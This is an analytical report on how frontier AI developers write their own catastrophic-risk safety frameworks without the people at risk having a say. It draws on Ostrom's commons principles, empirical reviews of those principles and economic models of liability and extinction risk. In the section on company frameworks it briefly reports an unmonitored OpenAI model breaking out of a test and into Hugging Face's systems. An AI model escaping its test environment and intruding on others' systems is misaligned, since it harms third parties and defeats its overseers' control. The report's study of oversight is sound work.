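# Catastrophic AI risk and the people excluded from developers' rule-making

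## Background: self-governed commons and the safety rules AI developers write

A commons is a resource that many people use and from which it is hard to exclude users, such as a fishery or an irrigation system. Each user gains by taking more, but all of them lose if everyone does. Economists often held that preventing this required either a government to limit use or private owners, who have a reason to look after their property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered cases in which the users instead wrote the limits themselves and enforced them on one another. Her first example is the inshore fishery at Alanya, Turkey, which she knew from Fikret Berkes's research.

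About 100 fishers work these waters, many of them in boats with a crew of two or three. In the early 1970s they fought over the best spots, sometimes violently. The race to reach those spots pushed up costs, and no crew could predict its catch. Members of the local cooperative, to which half the fishers belonged, began trying out ways to share the sites, and took more than a decade to get the rules right. Under those rules, the fishers meet each September to list everyone with a licence, whether or not they belong to the cooperative. They also list the usable sites, which are far enough apart that one boat's nets do not block the fish from the next. Then they draw lots for starting sites. Every boat moves one site east each day from September to January, and one site west each day from January to May, so that each crew gets an equal chance at the migrating fish.

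The rotation needs very little policing. A crew whose turn it is at a rich site will be there early in the morning, so a boat that sneaks in meets the people with the most reason to object. The other fishers back the rightful crew because they want the same protection when their own turn comes. They have settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse. The state plays a small part. National law lets cooperatives make local arrangements, and each year the fishers deposit their signed list with the mayor and the gendarmes. Ostrom doubted that central officials could have devised such a scheme, because the fishers knew the sites from working there and a ministry would have had to post full-time staff to learn enough to map them.

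Self-governance means that rules are made and enforced mainly by the parties whose conduct they govern. Alanya is an unusually clear example because the same hundred or so fishers obey the rules, watch for cheating and live with the results, and some of them wrote the rules. If they space the fishing sites badly, their own catches suffer. Ostrom drew eight design principles from long-lasting commons like this one, including the participation principle, that most individuals affected by the working rules can take part in changing them. She also recognized that self-governance can fail. Users can misjudge how much grazing a pasture will bear, and powerful people who gain from the present arrangement can block the people who lose by it from changing the rules. She thought a group in that position may need outside help.

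### Developers and the people at risk

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Which models qualify changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the developers fund, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write many of the safety rules for their own conduct. This report concerns their rules on catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, vast economic loss or human extinction. Developers worry, for example, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or that an AI system could escape human control.

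Each company has decided for itself where catastrophe begins. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compared the wording of a dozen companies, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, set its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold is at least ten times higher than xAI's in deaths and a hundred times higher in dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and refers only to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

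Most of the harm from such an event would be what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and is not reflected in the activity's price. Fishers also impose externalities, as when a crew sets its nets across the path of the fish and takes part of its neighbours' catch. But at Alanya those neighbours are parties to the rules and meet the crew in the same coffeehouse. The victims of an engineered pandemic would mostly be people who had never dealt with the company whose model helped to make it. Outside risk-bearers are people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe but belong to no body that writes developers' safety rules. They include nearly everyone alive and people not yet born.

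Safety from catastrophe is, roughly, a shared resource, although nobody harvests it. Everyone benefits from it, and each developer can deplete it by racing ahead. Anthropic reasons similarly in its policy that the overall risk depends on what several developers do, and that if one pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Herders on an open pasture face much the same problem, but most of the people who depend on safety from AI catastrophe are not developers.

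### How companies write their frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a group of AI companies committed to publishing frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. When Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, twelve companies had kept this commitment: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same commitment but had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the commitment nor published a framework.

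Most frameworks use if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability, sets a level at which that ability becomes worrying, and describes the safeguards it must have ready once testing shows that a model has reached that level. If the safeguards are not ready, the company should hold the model back. The levels should be based on a risk tolerance, which is the highest level of risk a decision-maker will accept, stated as probability and severity. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that never states its tolerance still reveals one through the safeguards it settles for. Outsiders find an unstated tolerance much harder to argue with.

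The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model of High capability could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model of Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

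Such a rule can make a developer stop work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its development work over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A coming model, Astra, appeared to have reached the Critical level for cyberattack, and under its framework OpenAI had committed to pausing at that point while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also discussed a second event, in which another of its unreleased models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

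The pause is decent evidence that a company's own rule can hold it back when it would rather go ahead. The break-in is a small example of an externality, because Hugging Face was harmed even though it had no part in deciding how closely OpenAI would watch its models. OpenAI responded by making new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing. It also announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, so the company that misjudged its model is also writing the replacement. OpenAI was still applying the old framework on 1 September 2026, when it confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

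Anthropic revises its framework more often. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, is the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to doing the latter on its own. Some conditional promises remain. For example, if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

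Anthropic's reason was that holding back alone, as in the herders' problem, might leave the world less safe. That may well be right, but the people who made this judgment were the ones the old promise constrained. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, even if many people had taken its commitments as binding.

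The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. The trust is the closest thing to an outside participant in this process. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust on changes to the policy, and the public does not choose the trustees. Outsiders sometimes prompt changes by pointing out problems. Anthropic (2026) credited readers with spotting two unclear passages that it then fixed in version 3.1, though it described neither fix as a significant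 change of substance.

The most important judgement in the policy comes in those risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway. So a handful of people, perhaps in good faith, weigh benefits and dangers on behalf of the world and publish their reasoning. Anthropic itself writes in the policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

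On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for legislation on audits, risk assessment and the speed of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside testers with access like that of employees. These are substantial steps, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably not have taken them. But Anthropic was free not to take them. Evaluators also only inspect a company's conduct and do not decide how much risk it may run, whereas the fishers at Alanya did both the inspecting and the deciding.

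### The industry's forum and the law

The companies also work on standards together. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023, identifies best practices and helps its members share information about threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board.

The Frontier Model Forum originally promised to establish an advisory board "over the coming months", with people from diverse backgrounds, and to consult civil society and governments. In September 2024 it was still describing a global advisory board, which would include academics and civil society, as a future plan. By September 2026 its description of its governance did not mention an advisory board. It is unclear whether the board ever met. Even if it did, its members would only have advised the Forum, and the companies would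 have kept the votes.

The companies' frameworks have since become a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

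A promise that a company could once drop without penalty now has some legal force, and Californians had a say in that change through their legislature. But the law mostly holds a company to what it has written itself, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising less. Some companies now keep two sets of documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company's most demanding commitments can therefore be in the document it is freest to rewrite.

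### Whether companies ask anyone outside

The best measurement of how much of a role outsiders have in these documents is the assessment by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. The median company scored 18% overall, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

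One criterion that directly concerns outside risk-bearers is whether a company seeks outside guidance or public input when it sets its risk tolerance. Almost every company scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10%, the mark for barely touching on a subject, because it mentioned "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums. Research papers are not public input, and industry forums consist largely of other companies. The same study found that no company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Several described outcomes they wanted to avoid, some in detail, but none specified how likely such an outcome would have to be before they stopped. The public would therefore have had no figure to comment on even if a company had invited comments.

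Those zeros are based on company documents, so they may miss consultation that a company never wrote down. OpenAI does state in its framework that it engages experts from outside the company. Companies also don't always do what they commit to. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on the model, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The scoring rewards the presence of a commitment whatever its quality, so even a token consultation could have earned marks. Scoring also involves judgement. Several researchers checked the scores and published their reasons, but SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, a connection the study discloses. The study also sets a deliberately high standard by comparing AI developers with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices.

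The frameworks have also changed since the study, which scored Anthropic's version 2.2 from May 2025. Anthropic has since completely rewritten that policy. The newer version gives outside reviewers a larger role, and they may recommend further reductions in risk. However, their main task is to judge whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound, and the policy still has no step for asking the public how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic would probably still score close to zero on this one criterion. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework has a section on input from external experts. This is useful, but working outside the company does not make experts representatives of the people at risk.

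None of this proves that the rules are bad. A careful engineer can write a good safety rule for a bridge she will never cross, and many of the resource users in Ostrom's book ruined what they lived on. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, much as the fishers of Alanya knew their waters. But the fishers who set the limits were also the ones who would go hungry if the limits were wrong, and developers are not in that position. Does it matter that the people most exposed to an AI catastrophe have no part in deciding how much risk companies take?

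## What Ostrom's participation principle says and where it applies

Ostrom's third design principle is that, in the commons that lasted, "most individuals affected by the operational rules can participate in modifying the operational rules". An AI catastrophe would affect nearly everyone, and almost nobody outside the companies can modify a developer's rules, so developers seem to fail a condition that successful commons meet. Whether they do depends on what Ostrom meant by "affected" and on which commons she studied.

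Ostrom used "design principle" to mean a condition that helps explain why an institution survived and why generation after generation kept its rules. She drew her list of principles from irrigation systems, forests and mountain pastures in Spain, the Philippines, Japan and Switzerland. The youngest was more than a century old and the oldest more than a thousand years old. She called the list speculative and was not yet willing to say that its principles were necessary for success, so by her account a group that breaks the third principle may still succeed.

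Operational rules govern day-to-day conduct: who may take what, when and where, who keeps watch, and what happens to people who cheat. Collective-choice rules determine how people make and change operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who is eligible to take part in that process. At Alanya, moving one site east each day is an operational rule, and the procedure by which the fishers could drop the rotation is a collective-choice rule. Anthropic's duty to publish regular risk reports is an operational rule, while the provision that its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust is a collective-choice rule. The participation principle concerns collective-choice rules, so outside evaluators who only inspect a company's conduct do not satisfy it.

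### Why it helps when users write the rules

Ostrom's first reason is that people who deal with a resource and with one another every day know when a rule fits badly and can adjust it. No single scheme would have suited all the irrigation systems of eastern Spain, which differ a great deal even where they are fairly close together. Alicante has had a large dam since 1594, so its farmers know roughly how much water is coming and can buy it by the hour at a Sunday auction. Valencia lacks that storage, and its farmers take water in a fixed order, each using as much as the crops need. In drier Murcia and Orihuela, the rules also limit how long each farmer may keep a gate open.

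Experts can improve on the users' rules by one measure and still do worse overall. A federation of nine irrigation communities in the Philippines divides its water roughly according to the labour and materials each community contributes. Siy, whose fieldwork Ostrom used, found that a different division would have raised output on the lower land without reducing it upstream. But it would also have meant renegotiating how much work each community owed, and some might not have managed their new share. Members downstream reported shortages more often, but nobody surveyed about the main irrigation problems complained about how the federation shared out the water. Where outside experts designed systems for technical efficiency without involving the irrigators, they often got neither the efficiency nor enough cooperation to deliver water regularly.

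Her second reason concerns obedience. Agreeing to a rule is easier than keeping it in a dry season, when stolen water might save a whole crop. No outside authority had enough presence in these places to enforce the rules from day to day, so the users had to do it. Ostrom explained their behavior using quasi-voluntary compliance, an idea from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers. People pay taxes without being forced as long as they believe that most others are paying and that the scheme delivers what it promised, and they believe this partly because cheats face punishment. Each user of a commons similarly promises to keep the rules, except in dire emergencies, if the others do.

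Nobody can sensibly make that promise without a way to check on the others. Users who write their own rules can learn from experience which ones are easy to enforce. Taking turns, for example, makes cheating easy to spot, both on irrigation canals and in the fishery at Alanya. Irrigators in Spain also employ guards, who keep part of the fines, and can dismiss them for slacking. Users who watch their neighbours learn whether it still makes sense to limit their own use. They also know one another well enough to judge when to be lenient. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the forest rules, some by cutting trees above the permitted size. Inspectors kept quiet because they could see that people were desperate and expected the hardship to pass. The villagers took no more than they needed, and the forest survived.

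Both reasons concern people who use the resource and have to obey the rules. Someone in Lima who has never used a frontier model has no firsthand knowledge of it to contribute and no rules to follow. She may still have a moral claim to a say, but these two arguments give little reason to expect that including her would make a developer's rules work better.

### Two readings of "affected"

A rule affects both the people it binds and the people who would suffer from what it allows. A catch limit affects a fisher in both ways, because she must stop fishing when she reaches it and loses her income if it is too high.

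Ostrom's wording mostly suggests the first sense. She defined operational rules by their effect on users' decisions about taking from the resource, and she based the principle on users' direct contact with the resource. Her later restatement, in a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), is less clear. A table refers to people "affected by harvesting and protection rules", which sounds like the harvesters, while the main text refers to those "affected by a resource regime", which could include many more. She also supports participation there because people who take part are more likely to think the rules fair.

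Ostrom probably did not intend to change the meaning. In a village fishery or on an irrigation canal, the two groups are nearly the same people, so she had little need to choose between them. Even the unborn were linked to the rule-makers, because users expected their children and grandchildren to inherit the land.

Frontier AI developers come close to meeting the principle on the first reading, because a frontier safety framework binds the company and the company's leaders write it. Ordinary employees, whom the framework also binds, have less of a say. On the second reading developers fail almost completely, since billions of outsiders who bear the risk have no vote. Anyone who cites the principle against developers is therefore relying on the second reading, and needs evidence from places where the rule-makers and the potential victims were different people.

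### The cases Ostrom left out

Ostrom deliberately excluded such places. She studied only small, renewable resources within one country, where between 50 and 15,000 people were affected and depended heavily on the resource for their income. These users could seriously harm one another, but she left out situations where "participants can produce major external harm for others". That excluded all asymmetrical pollution, such as a factory polluting the water of a town downstream that cannot pollute the factory's water in return. She also left out groups that could form a cartel and push up prices. In both cases, the group's decisions harm people outside it.

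Ostrom chose small commons for the same reason that biologists often study a process in an organism that shows it clearly, even if that organism is not typical. People whose livelihood depends on a fishery have every reason to organize, so if they fail, it cannot be because they did not care. This is a sensible way to learn how self-governance arises, but it means that she did not set out to study groups that governed themselves well at their neighbours' expense.

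An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case of the harm Ostrom set aside. Most of the victims would have no comparable power to harm the developer, and many would live in other countries. Her findings therefore neither support nor refute self-governance where outsiders bear the harm. The fishers at Alanya were risking their own catch, so their case is not a precedent for developers writing their own rules on catastrophic risk. Nor does the third principle prove that those rules will fail if the public is excluded.

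### Evidence from 49 cases

The principle has held up fairly well in the settings where it applies. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and coded 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries and similar resources. They recorded whether each case was a long-term success or a clear failure, and whether each design principle was present. Forty-nine cases had enough information to assess the participation principle.

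| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected individuals could help change the rules | 20 | 7 |
| They could not | 6 | 16 |

Communities with participation succeeded 74% of the time, and those without it 27% of the time. The effect size was 0.466, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. If participation and success were unrelated, a pattern this strong would appear only about once in a thousand samples. Still, 13 of the 49 cases did not fit the pattern. Cox and colleagues split some of the principles into parts and tested eleven conditions. Participation had the sixth-largest effect size. The largest, 0.792, was for having monitors who belong to the community or answer to it.

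Coding of this kind cannot show that participation caused the success. A thriving village may find it easier to hold meetings. Cox and colleagues describe similar reverse causation in Indian forest villages, where forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. The principles may also go together, but the reviewers had to test each one separately because so many entries were blank. Something else could also cause both participation and success. Singleton and Taylor, critics discussed in the review, argued that what Ostrom's successful cases really shared was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". If so, people may give one another a say because they can hurt one another, and giving outsiders a seat would not create that mutual vulnerability.

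When the coders' impression of a case differed from the original author's, they also followed the author, and they did not have two people code every case. Studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them at least as strongly as studies that set out to assess them, so there is little sign that researchers who admired her found what they were looking for. The measure of success is a bigger problem for outside risk-bearers. Success meant that the community managed its own resource well over the long term, so a village that saved its forest by sending its loggers into the next valley could have counted as a success.

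Cox and colleagues also pass on a warning from Cleaver and Skjølsvold that the principle may exist in form while powerful local people or outside officials control what happens. In Endabeg, a village in Tanzania, all residents belonged to the assembly responsible for communal grazing land, but it did not work as a decision-making body and the management of the land failed. In her 2009 chapter, Ostrom similarly warns that where a local elite makes most of the decisions, the policies will mainly benefit that elite. A yes-or-no code records this problem only if the original author noticed it. Some of the seven failures with participation may have been of this sort, in which case genuine participation works better than the figures suggest. The critics did not claim that genuine participation does harm. Their worry applies easily to AI, where a company could appoint a public panel, ignore it and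 still appear to satisfy the principle.

### Pollution, software and companies

Several researchers have since tried the principles on problems closer to the ones Ostrom set aside. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, looked at two "negative commons", where people add to a shared burden instead of drawing on a shared stock. These were the world's electronic waste, and faulty or malicious code in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs about 63% of servers. They reviewed ten papers on waste policy and 53 email discussions from 2025 in which maintainers, each responsible for part of the kernel, rejected proposed changes.

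In waste governance, they found that exclusion was associated with problems. The Basel Convention, which restricts the movement of hazardous waste across borders, lets only states take part in decisions. That leaves out the informal workers who handle most of the global flow, many of whom burn cables for copper or use acid to extract gold. In South Africa, a producers' forum sidelined other important groups, which led to a crisis of legitimacy and then paralysis. The Netherlands did better with a council in which producers and municipalities jointly evaluate the system. The informal workers count as affected on either reading, since the rules can outlaw their trade and the fumes damage their health.

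Linux scored well on participation. The community chooses the maintainers, contributors sometimes persuade a maintainer to reverse a rejection, and pressure from contributors helped to produce a code of conduct. But the participants are the people who write and review the code. A kernel bug that crashes a hospital's server does not give the hospital a vote. So Linux is good evidence for giving a say to the people bound by the rules, but weak evidence for giving one to everyone at risk. If anything, it shows that specialists can protect many outsiders fairly well, at least when anyone may propose a fix and the arguments take place in public, which is not how frontier developers work.

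Zhou and Ianchenko's two cases differ too much to isolate the effect of participation, and they did not measure how much either system achieved overall. A maintainer must approve every change to the kernel, whereas exporters can pass off waste as used goods, and that difference alone may explain much of the contrast. They also did not study a negative commons where the aim is to stop producing the harmful thing, which is arguably the closest match for a catastrophe.

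Companies are a poor fit for another reason. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues that participation most sharply separates a commons from a firm, where owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which works by statute. By that test, a frontier developer is not a self-governing commons, even though it writes its own rules. Garrido-Merchán has in mind groups that share data, computing power or models, such as the BigScience workshop, which built openly licensed language models on publicly granted supercomputers. The paper classifies such groups and does not test whether participation makes them safer. Firms also lack much of what held Ostrom's villages together, because people in a firm can leave easily, often share little history and have very unequal power.

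Evidence from larger systems is limited. Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014), in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, compared five of them, including the treaty that protects the ozone layer and the control of pollution in the Rhine. They found support for clear boundaries, monitoring, sanctions, conflict resolution and rules that fit local conditions. Support for the remaining principles, including participation, was only moderate to weak. The Rhine is the closest of the five to the asymmetrical pollution that Ostrom excluded, because eight countries share its basin and the downstream stretches had serious pollution. Under agreements among the states along the river, levels of several pollutants fell by half between the 1960s and the 1990s. Fleischman and colleagues meant their comparison to generate hypotheses, and five cases are probably too few to test them.

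*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) dealt most directly with harm to outsiders, and included the risks of emerging technologies. Stern observed that the harm from overusing local commons stays among the users, while the harm from overusing global ones falls mainly on other people, often on other continents or in future generations. Stern therefore reworded the third principle: "Ensure meaningful participation of the range of interested and affected parties in developing rules." This clearly adopts the second reading of "affected". It also has a different basis from the original. Global commons offer few successes to learn from, so Stern relied on research into public participation more generally.

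Stern doubted that the new version would be easy to apply. The affected parties may number in the billions, and the science can be too hard even for experts to understand. Leaving resource users free to govern themselves, which helped in the villages Ostrom studied, can be counterproductive when they can shift the harm onto others. Stern also asked what would lead the worst polluters to write protective rules if most of the damage falls on other people.

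## How much of a catastrophe's cost developers would bear themselves

Stern's question about polluters applies to frontier AI developers too, and the answer depends partly on the share of loss borne, φ, which is the fraction of a catastrophe's total loss that the developer would suffer. A company that would suffer the whole loss has a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody else has a say in its rules, but that reason is much weaker if it would suffer only a thousandth of the loss.

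### A simple model of safety spending

Suppose a developer spends x on safety, which cuts the chance of a catastrophe from p₀ to p₀e^(−kx). The constant k measures how effectively the spending reduces risk. Each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so the first billion reduces the risk more than the fifth. If the catastrophe happens, the total loss is L, and the developer bears φL of it.

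Someone who cared equally about everybody's costs would minimise the safety spending plus the expected loss:

x + p₀e^(−kx)L

More spending is worthwhile as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. If p is the remaining risk, another dollar reduces the expected loss by kpL, so total cost is lowest when kpL = 1, at a risk of 1/(kL). The developer ignores other people's losses, so it uses φL in place of L and stops spending at a risk of 1/(kφL), which is 1/φ times as high. If it bears a tenth of the loss, it stops at ten times the risk that minimises total cost, whatever the values of k and L.

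To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the risk without any safety spending is 1%, the loss is $10 trillion, and k is 0.5 per $1 billion, so that each $1 billion spent removes about 39% of the remaining risk.

| Developer's share of the loss (φ) | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7.8 billion | 0.02% | $2 billion |
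| 10% | $3.2 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| 2% or less | Nothing | 1% | $100 billion |

The developer with a 10% share saves $4.6 billion by spending $3.2 billion on safety instead of $7.8 billion. Its own expected loss rises by $1.8 billion, leaving it $2.8 billion ahead, while everyone else's rises by $16.2 billion. At a share of 2% or less, even the first dollar spent on safety reduces the developer's expected loss by less than a dollar. The 1/φ rule no longer holds below a 2% share, because the risk cannot rise above its starting level of 1%.

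The model assumes a single developer that pays for safety itself, knows how well that spending works and cares only about its own average financial result. Real developers differ from this in ways that affect the outcome. Concern for other people has the same effect as a higher φ. If the developer with a 10% share also counted each dollar that strangers lose as 30 cents of its own, it would stop reducing risk at 2.7 times the best level instead of ten times. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that these companies consider more than the next quarter's revenue.

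A developer that bore the entire loss but thought the starting risk was a tenth of its true size would also stop reducing the risk at ten times the best level. OpenAI admitted that it made an error of this kind in failing to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. So a high φ does not guarantee safety, and outsiders with every reason to be careful could still choose badly if they knew much less than the developer.

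### Losses too large to pay for

Courts can raise φ by making a company pay for the harm it causes, but no company can pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this limit with nearly the same model. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident with $100,000 of liability just like one with $30,000, since either would take everything. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on making it safe. Shavell proved that if injurers must pay for every accident they cause, those with assets below a certain level will take no care, and those above it will take more care the more they own.

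For AI, this means that φ shrinks as the catastrophe grows. Frontier developers are very valuable. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a stock-market listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Suppose that a developer could lose at most $1 trillion. It would bear 10% of the loss in a $10 trillion catastrophe, as in the invented example, but 0.1% in a $1,000 trillion catastrophe. It would spend $3.2 billion on safety in both cases, because it could lose the same $1 trillion. The spending that minimises total cost would rise from $7.8 billion to $17 billion, so in the larger case the developer would accept a thousand times as much risk as it would at that level of spending.

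Losses can easily reach this scale when deaths are included. The US government generally values a life at $10 million when it sets safety rules, according to Gilson (2026), so a million deaths would amount to a loss of $10 trillion, and a hundred million deaths to $1,000 trillion.

Shavell also found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because injurers who take proper care avoid liability altogether and so have more reason to take it. But with the invented numbers, a developer would still need to have about $3.7 trillion to lose before full care became its cheapest option. A negligence rule also requires a court to know what proper care would have been, which is difficult with a technology this new. Liability insurance could make more money available to pay for damage, though an insurer's assets are also finite.

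The calculation so far leaves out the benefits of AI, many of which also go to outsiders. Suppose releasing a model would bring the world $100 billion in benefits but carry a 0.5% chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the world could expect to gain from the release. A developer that received 3% of the benefits and bore 10% of the loss would expect to gain $3 billion and lose $5 billion, so it would not release the model. People who might have been cured of a disease with the model's help would suffer from that decision, and they have no part in writing the developer's rules either.

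A developer is too cautious when its share of the loss is larger than its share of the benefits, and too reckless when it is smaller. Its share of the loss falls once the loss exceeds what it can pay. If the possible loss were $1,000 trillion, the same developer would bear 0.1% of it and still collect 3% of the benefits. A company could therefore be too careful about moderate harms and far too careless about the worst ones.

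### "Developers would die too"

Bankruptcy protects a company's owners from some of the financial loss in a catastrophe, but not from extinction. The people who run AI companies could lose their own lives and families, so perhaps they already have enough incentive to prevent such a disaster.

The reply that developers would be in danger too applies only to catastrophes that would reach them. An event that killed a million people at random would kill about one person in 8,000, so any particular executive would very probably survive. The reply is much stronger for extinction. A company with 5,000 staff would account for fewer than one in a million of the deaths, but this would not make its staff careless, because they value their own lives about as much as other people value theirs.

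In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones worked out how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the model, everyone enjoys the same growth and everyone dies if things go wrong, so the best level of risk is the same for one person as for eight billion. Even entirely selfish developers would therefore choose the same level of risk as a selfish public, if they stood to gain what everyone else gains and felt the same about risk.

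Jones first supposes that AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, and that each year of using it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. People should keep using AI until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is ten.

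How long they should continue depends on γ, a measure of risk aversion that reflects how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, they should continue for 40 years if γ is 1, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, they should not start at all for either value of γ. Jones made up these yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

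A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. These are the highest chances of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Immediate infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because consumption can benefit a person only up to a limit. Halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, justifies far more risk, because people would then be weighing one chance of dying against another.

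Some insiders put the danger above several of these limits. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, Axios reported, and Elon Musk of xAI has put the risk as high as 20%. At a γ of 2 or 3, faster growth alone would not justify a risk that large, but halving the death rate would. So people who believe these figures and build AI anyway are not necessarily careless with their own lives. They may expect AI to extend life enormously, mind risk less than most people do, or think the danger would exist without them.

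Wealth should make an AI executive who cares only about consumption more cautious than most people outside the company. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and should accept larger gambles than rich people. When γ is 2, the formula implies that someone with average US consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. The limit is about 0.14% for someone who consumes ten times as much and 4% for someone who consumes half as much.

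But insiders can also gain power, fame and a place in history, which may lose their appeal more slowly than extra wealth does. They also give up more than other people do by being cautious. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person if a life is worth $10 million. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth $500 million for a company's 5,000 staff and $34 trillion for the roughly 340 million people in the United States. A company that counted only its own staff's lives would refuse to pay $1 billion for that reduction.

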